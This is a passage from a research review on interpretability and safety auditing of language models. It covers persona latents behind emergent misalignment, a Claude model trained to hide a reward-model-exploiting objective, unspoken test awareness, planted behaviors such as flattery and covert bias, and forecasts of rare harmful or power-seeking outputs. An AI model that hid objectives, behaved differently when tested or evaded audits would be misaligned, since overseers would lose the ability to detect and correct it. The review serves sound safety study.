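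This evidence makes extreme crowding unlikely in Gemma's dictionaries, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of waste. The budget model assumes that each latent serves only one feature, which excludes both absorption and combinations such as "blue square". A dictionary could use many latents for combinations even if no two latents pointed in nearly the same direction.

### Two remedies

A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each of which includes all the latents of the one before. As *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, each nested dictionary must reconstruct the activations with only its own latents. The reconstruction loss becomes a sum over the sizes m:

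Σₘ ‖x − b − Σᵢ₌₁..ₘ fᵢ dᵢ‖²

If "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "short" is only in a larger one, the smallest can't use the "short" latent to supply the S direction. Training then favors a "starts with S" latent that fires on the word "short".

In Jin and colleagues' tests, the design reduced the absorption rate to 3.6%, compared with 19% for Batch TopK, averaged over five training runs. The average similarity of a latent to its nearest neighbor fell from 0.33 to 0.19, which suggests that fewer latents overlap. The copies preserved the model's predictions slightly less well, with a score of 0.960 instead of 0.962.

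In Tian and colleagues' tests, sensitivity still fell as Matryoshka dictionaries grew. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the nested design needs more computation and doesn't guarantee the same useful latents in every training run.

Jin and colleagues propose a different remedy, consistency regularization. An ordinary sparsity penalty treats each token separately, so it can't tell whether one latent handled a concept throughout or several took turns. Their extra penalty looks at a whole batch of tokens. For each latent i and its nearest neighbor j in direction, it is proportional to

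s² × (‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

Here s is their cosine similarity, set to zero if negative, and ‖zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared activations over the batch. Suppose a concept occurs on four tokens with strength 1. If one latent fires on all four, the part in brackets is √4, or 2. If two latents fire on two tokens each, it is √2 + √2, or about 2.83. The ordinary penalty would be the same in both cases. The factor s² keeps the new penalty near zero for latents that point in unrelated directions.

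The new penalty reduced both splitting and absorption compared with Batch TopK, without making the reconstructions worse. Matryoshka dictionaries still had lower rates of both in the main comparison. The penalty also worked on two 8-billion-parameter models. Its main risk is suppressing real distinctions between features whose directions happen to be similar.

Neither remedy determines how many features a model has, because researchers still choose the dictionary's size. A Matryoshka dictionary at least makes that choice visible by providing a short, general list of features and longer, more detailed lists for the same model.

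### Whether retrained dictionaries agree

Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ because training starts from random weights. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely measure this difference. To compute their score, they pair each latent in one dictionary with one in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then average the cosine similarity of the pairs, ignoring sign. A score of 1 means the two dictionaries contain the same directions.

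For dictionaries with about 16,000 latents on Pythia-160M, a small open model, the best designs reached an agreement score of about 0.80. One of these was TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on each token. The score is encouraging, since Song and colleagues cite earlier work that found overlap as low as 30% between standard dictionaries. But they chose each design's training settings to maximize agreement, so dictionaries trained for other purposes may agree less.

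Agreement depended strongly on how often the latents fired:

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Similarity also varied more within the two rarest groups than within the other three, so some rare latents probably recur almost exactly while others have no close counterpart. Paired latents with low similarity generally represented different concepts. When a language model rated how closely the descriptions of paired latents matched, on a scale from 1 to 10, pairs with a similarity above 0.58 scored 8.3 on average. Those below 0.34, about 8% of all pairs, averaged between 1.7 and 3.3.

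Experiments on artificial data suggest why rare latents are unstable. When Song and colleagues gave a dictionary 80 latents to represent 800 features, common features received a disproportionate share. A group of features twice as frequent as another received about 2.6 times as many latents. That left too few latents to cover the rare groups, so different runs could represent different parts of them.

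Too many latents also made dictionaries from different runs disagree. With 160 latents for 80 features, a dictionary matched the true features with a score of 0.95, but two such dictionaries matched each other at only 0.77. Several latents could represent the same feature almost equally well, and different runs ended up with different ones. Two dictionaries can therefore disagree without either being wrong, and they can also share the same errors, since the training objective rewards absorption in every run.

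### What holds across dictionaries

A count of top-ranked latents may be stable across retraining but still depend on the dictionary's size. Retraining the GPT-2 dictionary from other random starting points barely changed Elimadi's count of the latents that carry 90% of the attribution, but a much larger dictionary might need many more to reach 90%.

Estimates of how heavy the tail is are also unreliable when they come from latents. In the earlier extrapolation to 1.2 billion features, the exponents from the two Gemma dictionaries gave missing shares 16 percentage points apart. The choice of dictionary alone could explain this gap.

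Some measurements change much less. Leask and colleagues give these figures for their GPT-2 dictionaries, all trained with the same sparsity penalty:

| Latents in the dictionary | Active per token | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 44 | 96.5% |
| 49,152 | 42 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 44 | 98.0% |

Beyond the smallest dictionaries, the number of latents active on a token hardly changed with dictionary size, although a different penalty would change it. The claim that a few dozen latents are active at a time is therefore more robust than the claim that a few hundred matter across a body of text. The share of the loss recovered by the complete dictionary also depends far less on how the dictionary divides up concepts, though it still hides rare failures.

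Claims about groups of latents should also carry over between dictionaries better than claims about single latents. If eleven San Francisco latents have replaced one, ablating all eleven together should have roughly the same effect as ablating the original, even though each looks unimportant on its own. Splitting doesn't affect counts of neurons or edges, because those are parts of the model itself.

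The order in which concepts gain latents also seems stable. In all three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, common concepts were more likely than rare ones to have a latent. But the number of rare latents and their individual meanings may change from one dictionary to the next. A count of rare latents may include fragments and combinations of common features, and it may miss rare features that the dictionary had no room for.

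## Misaligned models traced to a few features

A dictionary can be useful for safety even if it misses most of a model's rare features. If a dangerous behavior depends on a few prominent latents, researchers may still find its cause. The strongest evidence that this can happen comes from models that became broadly malicious after a little training on a narrow task.

### How narrow training causes broad misbehavior

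Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on bad advice has the same effect. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o misbehave broadly, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, for example, the model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

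The researchers gave each model 44 prompts that might draw out bad behavior, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded the answers, and the misalignment score is the share that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues searched for the cause in a dictionary of 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o as it was before chat training. They began by measuring how much each latent's average activation rose after fine-tuning:

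Δᵢ = (average fᵢ after fine-tuning) − (average fᵢ before fine-tuning)

The averages cover the tokens of the 44 test prompts. The researchers averaged Δᵢ over nine misaligned models and ranked the latents by the result.

They then tested the top 1,000 latents by steering, which means adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations at every token. They steered the original GPT-4o with each latent at the same strength and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment. For each of these, they looked for the greatest strength that left no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. This gave them a final list of ten.

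The search never steered with the other 99.95% of the latents in the dictionary. The ranking counts only increases in activation, so the search could have missed a latent that affects behavior by becoming less active after fine-tuning.

Each latent's number is its rank by rise in activation, so the numbers show how well that rise predicts an effect. The four strongest latents ranked 10, 31, 55 and 89, and the other six ranged from 249 to 573. None of the ten was in the top nine, and testing only the top 100 would have found just the four strongest.

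### The "toxic persona" latent

Latent 10, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, had the largest effect of the ten. It activates most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks in which the user asks the model to play a character without rules. Steering GPT-4o with it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. Steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction suppressed their misalignment. Most of the other nine latents respond to sarcasm or to some kind of fiction.

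Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the representation of a character who would give such advice, so the model also picks up that character's other habits. In direct support of this, steering the original model with latent 10 made it better at predicting every set of wrong advice and worse at predicting almost every set of correct advice.

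The change in this latent's activation separated the misaligned models from the normal ones without error. But nine of the misaligned models had also been used to choose the latent, so a test on new models would be harder.

The latent also gave early warning of misalignment, because its activation had already risen when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were wrong and the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad.

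Even in this unusually clear case, no single latent explained all the bad behavior. Steering with latent 10 produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm latents did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model's mix of bad behaviors matched the effect of any single latent.

A version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests scored zero on the 44 prompts but deceived users more often than before, for example by confidently answering questions that required tools it didn't have. Latent 10 was more active in this model too, but steering with it did not increase this kind of deception. A new search found a latent for one character lying to another, and steering with that latent did increase it. So a prominent latent can be a sign that something is wrong without being the cause.

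### The same search in open models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Only 7% to 27% of the latents changed their average activation at all, and a small fraction accounted for most of the total change.

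The size of a latent's change didn't predict how much misalignment it caused when the researchers steered with it, which makes this heavy concentration less encouraging for anyone who wants to explain only the top few latents. Most of the 200 latents with the largest increases had no obvious connection to alignment, and many tracked things like the structure of the prompt. Vetter and colleagues therefore read descriptions of the latents and picked about 30 candidates per model. About 20% of these caused misalignment.

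Choosing latents by their descriptions worked much better than choosing them at random. In three of the models, the researchers also steered with 50 latents drawn at random from the same top 200. At the best strength for each latent, the random latents produced misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones. But a latent with an unremarkable or mistaken description would not have been chosen, however much harm it could cause.

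The latent with the strongest effect was in Gemma 3 27B and responds to jailbreaks that ask for an evil assistant. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning reached at most 35%. Steering can evidently push a latent further than fine-tuning does, so the size of the steering effect doesn't show how much of the fine-tuned model's misbehavior the latent explains. Intervening on the latents that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 also didn't reliably remove it from the misaligned versions of those models.

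Researchers still disagree about whether "persona" is the right word for what these latents represent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two rival accounts that involve no persona. One attributes the effect to a stronger tendency to follow instructions, combined with a perception that the instructions are hostile. The steering results don't depend on which account is right.

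### A hidden objective and four teams

In the persona study, the researchers knew what the misbehavior was before they began the search. But in an experiment published in March 2025, Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective.

The objective involved reward models, which are networks that score a chat model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) used the same model and describes how it learned the objective. Its training text included synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but others were not, such as an aversion to recommending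 a visit to the doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Dozens of odd habits therefore came from a single idea, exploiting the errors of reward models.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. Wang and colleagues report that some of the teams used sparse autoencoders to identify the problem and trace it to the training data.

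Later work suggests that the autoencoders contributed less than they first seemed to. Sam Marks of Anthropic, who helped run the experiment, pointed out that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, also worked well. Bricken and colleagues then replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents succeeded with a dictionary trained on the same data as the model, including the synthetic documents, but failed when those documents were left out of the dictionary's training data.

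Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the dictionary was acting as a complicated search engine for incriminating text. Similarly, in Anthropic's work on biological weapons, a dictionary found the relevant latents only after training on relevant text. If a model developed a bad objective by itself, there might be no document describing it.

### Turning activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, avoid the fixed list of latents altogether. The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation vector h and writes a short description z. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the pair for making this error small:

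‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. After full training, the descriptions preserved 60% to 80% of the variance of the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt, which suggested that the model was treating small cues as signs of the user's native language. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

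In another test, the user asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where Claude gave the answer, so the researchers doubted that it had planned to deceive anyone.

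The audit's most important finding for safety was that Claude sometimes appeared to recognize a test without saying so. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the descriptions indicated awareness of a test in 16% of runs of an evaluation for destructive actions while coding, though Claude never mentioned such a suspicion in those runs. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

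Nobody can check these percentages against the model's actual beliefs, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that the measure moves in the right direction. It tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic and rose when they steered Claude towards recognizing a test.

### Scores on the hidden-objective model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had an AI agent audit the model with the hidden objective. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model had learned that its habits exploited known errors in reward models. Without access to the training data, agents with natural language autoencoders succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without them succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with a sparse autoencoder.

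The sparse autoencoder found latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea behind them. The natural language autoencoder sometimes mentioned the Oxford study, although its own training text did not include the synthetic documents. It had an advantage because it started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it already had whatever that model had learned from those documents.

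This is progress, but a tool that finds a planted objective in about one run out of eight provides little reassurance when it finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If each audit has a 13% chance of finding an existing objective and never raises a false alarm, one clean audit lowers the 50% to only 47%. Ten independent clean audits would lower it to 20%, but repeated audits by the same agent with the same tools are unlikely to be independent.

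When agents could search the text from the first stage of training, which contained the synthetic documents, search alone worked well and the descriptions added nothing. The descriptions also didn't help agents find more of the model's odd habits. They mainly helped agents connect a habit with its cause.

### What the descriptions omit and invent

The descriptions miss 20% to 40% of the variance, and as with sparse autoencoders, the missing part could matter more than its size suggests. They are also biased towards prominent features from the start, because the verbalizer is trained on summaries that are supposed to list the four or five features most important for predicting the next token. A weak feature is unlikely to make that list, and mentioning it would barely improve the reconstruction.

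Some omissions depend on where the researchers look. When they trained the method on activations two-thirds of the way through the hidden-objective model, the descriptions mentioned some of the model's habits but not reward models. Reward models appeared only in descriptions from a layer just before the midpoint. In a test that gave Claude an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed awareness of the test less often than Claude's own words did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer, but even the descriptions of tokens next to an explicit statement of suspicion often omitted the suspicion.

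Such sampling is hard to avoid. Each activation needs a description of about 500 tokens, so covering every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. A model may also have information that it can't put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behavior that someone planted in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't know how often this happens.

The descriptions also contain made-up details. One description of a couplet about a rabbit quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. An auditor can easily catch such errors by checking the prompt, but can't as easily catch false statements about the model's reasoning. The rate of checkable false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. An auditor who relies on general themes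 and recurring claims will make fewer mistakes, but will also tend to dismiss anything that appears only once.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

Testing a tool on a single model with a hidden objective can't show how well the tool works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

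The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58% without using the model's internals. It had another language model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model.

The one exception was a model biased against AI regulation. The agent succeeded in one run out of 16 without a sparse autoencoder and in eight out of 16 with it, because it could base its questions on latents about regulation and government. But three other tools did better on that model, with 14 or 15 successes. In another case, the autoencoder found latents for the format of programming problems, which pointed towards the planted habit of faking solutions to impossible tasks. The agent saw these latents but didn't recognize what they meant, and still asked generic questions about puzzles and coding.

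Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. The average success rate across all tools ranged from 51.3% for models trained on documents about their own behavior to 22.2% for models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

### Detecting harmful requests at DeepMind

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether dictionaries contain a concept safety teams already know they want. The task was to tell from Gemma 2 9B's activations whether a user's request was harmful.

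The researchers compared a linear probe on the full activation vector with a sparse probe, which uses only a few of the dictionary's latents. They expected the sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts because it would have fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some prompts contained harmful text inside a harmless request, such as a request to repeat the text in capital letters. The score was the chance that a probe would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

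The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent couldn't fit the training examples well. About 20 latents together could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the dictionary further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

The researchers also trained linear probes on the dictionary's reconstruction, which includes every active latent. The table shows how much lower these probes scored than probes trained on the original activations.

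| Dictionary | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| With further training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Almost nothing seems to be missing on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones the original dictionary's score falls to about 0.95. The probe therefore misranks about one pair in 20, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 for the original activations. The reconstruction error evidently contained information that helps to recognize new jailbreaks, and a test on familiar prompts would not have shown this.

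Smith and colleagues offer four possible explanations and suspect that several apply. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The dictionary may represent the right concepts badly, or lack some of them. It may also represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones, in which case nothing would steer a sparse probe toward the meaningful ones. If harmful intent is a mixture of many concepts, explaining the top 20 latents would leave out part of what identifies it.

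The dictionary was still useful for checking the data. One latent separated the two classes well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. Fixing such flaws probably helped the linear probe too.

Marks replied that the experiment doesn't test whether a dictionary is complete. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce sparse probes that work better on new data, since that depends on whether classifiers benefit from using only a few concepts. Marks thinks a fairer test would let people read the latents and decide which ones the probe may use, as in the work on removing gender from a classifier that tells professors from nurses.

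A member of the DeepMind team answered that the size of the gap still counts against the dictionaries, because safety teams need to detect harmful intent. The team had also seen the dictionaries fail at other practical tasks, and it later gave research on them lower priority. Another commenter suggested predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, instead of how people label the prompt. The model's concept of harm could differ slightly from the human one, and a dictionary that captured it faithfully would then score worse against human labels.

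Marks is right that we can learn little from the experiment about how complete a dictionary is. But it does show that a safety team can't count on finding a short list of latents for a concept it cares about, even when the activations clearly contain the information.

### How the cases were selected

Most of the successes above began with a behavior that someone had already noticed or planted. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this helped them a lot. They had prompts that reliably produced the misbehavior, a grader to recognize it, and a copy of the model from just before a short fine-tuning run. Since the training was narrow and its effect was large, the cause was likely among the most visible changes inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly warn that their planted behaviors may be easier to find than problems that develop more diffusely.

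The selection also affects what people can learn from a list of successes. A behavior is concentrated if it depends on a few prominent features, and diffuse if it depends on many weak ones. As an invented example, suppose half of all dangerous behaviors are concentrated, and researchers can trace 80% of the concentrated ones but only 5% of the diffuse ones. Then 94% of the behaviors they trace will be concentrated. Even if only a tenth of all dangerous behaviors are concentrated, 64% of the traced ones will be. A series of clean explanations is therefore weak evidence about how many behaviors can be explained this way.

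Audits that rely on conversation are similarly skewed. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports tests on models with planted clinical biases based on race, gender or age. An AI auditor that could only talk to the models succeeded more often when they openly used the bias in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79). Models that act on a bias without mentioning it are more worrying, and these audits are more likely to miss them.

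This problem affects the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 less, because nobody had planted the behaviors. But the researchers had seen the foreign-language answers and the misreported result before they looked inside the model, and they were already looking for awareness of tests. They would have had no starting point for finding a behavior too rare to appear in any test.

Marks estimates that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value lies in discovering problems nobody anticipated, and attributes much of the rest to overseeing a known kind of reasoning when no data isolates it. A method that works only on known problems could still be very valuable for such oversight.

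As a step towards finding unknown problems, Wang and colleagues repeated their ranking without the 44 prompts, using only 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona latent fell from 10th place to 58th, and the three strongest sarcasm latents were between 45th and 73rd. Two of the ten latents dropped out of the top 1,000. A person reading descriptions of the top 100 could have found the four strongest latents without having seen the model misbehave. But that person would have had to recognize a latent for sarcastic advice as a warning sign, and couldn't have confirmed it by steering without some idea of which behavior to test for.

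## Rare outputs: estimating behavior that tests do not show

Some behaviors are too rare to turn up in any test of practical size, so an audit has no examples to examine. Suppose a model does something dangerous on one query in ten million. A test of 100,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing it. But if the model answers a billion queries a day, the behavior will occur about 100 times a day.

A test in which the behavior never appears still limits how common it can be. If the behavior has a small probability p on each query, the chance of not seeing it in n independent queries is approximately e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so if the behavior never appears in n queries, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. After 100,000 queries without the behavior, the bound is about one in 33,000, which would still allow 30,000 cases a day at a billion queries a day. Lowering the bound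 to one in ten million takes 30 million queries without the behavior.

Measuring the rate of a rare behavior takes even more samples. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) says a reliable estimate needs roughly 1/(η²p) samples, where p is the probability of the behavior and η is the relative error. For a behavior that occurs once in ten million queries, estimating the rate with a relative error of 10% would take about a billion samples.

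The 3/n bound also assumes that test queries resemble real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes making realistic tests from recent conversations with an older model by deleting its last answer and having the new model write one instead. In a study of about 1.3 million conversations, the predicted rates of bad behavior were typically off by a factor of 1.5. But OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behavior rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

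Some of the predictions were much further off. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that one behavior, using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, occurred 21 times as often as predicted. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what people asked.

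### Forecasting from queries that almost fail

A test can reveal more if researchers record how likely each query is to produce the behavior when the model samples an answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the query's elicitation probability. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 looks safe in an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability is 0.0001.

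Their method estimates the highest elicitation probability among a large number of queries from the highest ones in a small test. It first converts each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and has no upper limit. The method then assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line. Since about one query in n exceeds the highest score expected among n queries, this gives

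ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then use the fit to predict ψ for a larger n. In terms of the original probability p, −ln p shrinks as a power of n.

Suppose the highest elicitation probability is typically 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000. The exponent has gone from 8 to 6, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by 0.75:

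| Queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three shapes. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that falls exponentially, so the logarithm of the tail is a straight line.

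The theory doesn't determine which of the three shapes applies here. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel distribution by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's loss falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of compute grows. They suggest that drawing more queries and keeping the best is also a kind of optimization. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but evidence that the method works has to come from its forecasts.

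### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. The researchers mostly measured the probability that a Claude model would give one particular harmful sentence, or a key word within it, because this takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts and compared most of them with results for up to 90,000 queries. They also used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful output across as many as 500,000.

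The comparison method fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, so it estimated the extremes from typical queries. The table shows average errors as powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of 10.

| Quantity forecast | Fit to the ten highest scores | Fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
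| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Fitting the extremes was clearly better, but its average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Since 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of 10, some of the others must have been wrong by several orders of magnitude. It underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the fit to all scores. Underestimates matter because they can make an unsafe model look safe.

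The chance of at least one harmful output can be high even when no single query is very risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

Jones and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to test whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. When no system prompt in the small test made the bad answer more likely than the good one, forecasts of the bad answer's highest probability in the larger set were off by 0.14 on average. Forecasts from the fit to all scores were off by 0.18, so the advantage was smaller here.

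No forecast covered more than about a thousandfold increase in queries, and the test and deployment queries always came from the same source. The method would also fail if the risk jumped suddenly. If one query in a million contains something that makes the behavior almost certain, a test of 1,000 queries has only a 0.1% chance of including such a query. If the test misses it, the line through the ten highest scores would not predict the jump.

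*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) keeps this forecasting method fixed and fine-tunes the model so that its results on a small set of tasks better predict its worst results on a larger one. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the forecast can still miss bad results whose cause is absent from that collection.

### Measuring small probabilities for one query

The forecasts need an elicitation probability for every query, and measuring these by sampling takes a lot of compute. Testing only one answer per request can miss much of a model's harmful behavior. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer, but it complied with 74% at least once when sampled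 10,000 times per request.

To reduce the number of samples, they used importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where the event is more common and then corrects for the change:

estimate = (1/k) Σⱼ [p(xⱼ)/q(xⱼ)] × h(xⱼ)

Here p is the original distribution, q is the altered one, k is the number of samples, and h is 1 if sample xⱼ shows the behavior and 0 otherwise. Suppose a behavior has a one-in-a-million probability under p, and q makes every output that shows it 10,000 times as likely. In 5,000 samples from q, the behavior should appear about 50 times. Each appearance gets a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimate is (50 × 1/10,000) / 5,000, or one in a million.

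For q, Angell and colleagues used a copy of the model steered toward harmful answers. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to give about the same estimates. But they could check this only for the more common cases, because 10,000 ordinary samples are too few for good estimates of probabilities far below one in 10,000.

Small changes in wording had large effects. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but an innocent rewording raised it to 19%. A low probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will refuse the same request when other people word it differently.

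The researchers also used 30% of 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests to predict the highest risks among the rest, and the predictions were good. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the 309 requests would have appeared in both parts. The result is stronger evidence that the method can predict the effects of new wordings than that it can predict those of new subjects.

### Searching for inputs or extrapolating from activations

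Another approach is to estimate how often a model fails over a range of inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a small version of this problem, using models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python code tokens that end in a colon. For each kind, they chose 256 tokens that the model ranked as the most likely next token on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs.

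They obtained the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. (Even the "true" rates are rough at the bottom of the range, since a one-in-a-billion token would come up only about four times.)

Two of the methods used importance sampling over inputs. One treated each position separately, raising the probability of tokens that tended to favor the target. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk towards promising inputs, so it could find tokens that favor the target only in combination.

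The main alternative estimates how often the model would produce a target token without searching for an input that produces it. It records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs and splits each one into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then pairs every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

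Both kinds of importance sampling did better than this extrapolation, which did better than a simple bell-curve estimate. The method that treats positions separately worked best on the smaller models, and the random walk worked best on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens.

They were still interested in extrapolation, because searching for inputs that produce a rare output can be hopeless. Suppose a model computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to make its output look random. Nobody could find an input that gives a particular output, but anyone could easily estimate that output's probability by treating all outputs as equally likely. A search for examples would also fail to find a dangerous behavior whose trigger was equally well hidden.

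In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found weaknesses in both approaches on the same benchmark. Importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest outputs and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates using the true rates, which nobody would have in practice. Extrapolation's estimates tended to be too high, because two parts of an activation can be uncorrelated without being independent.

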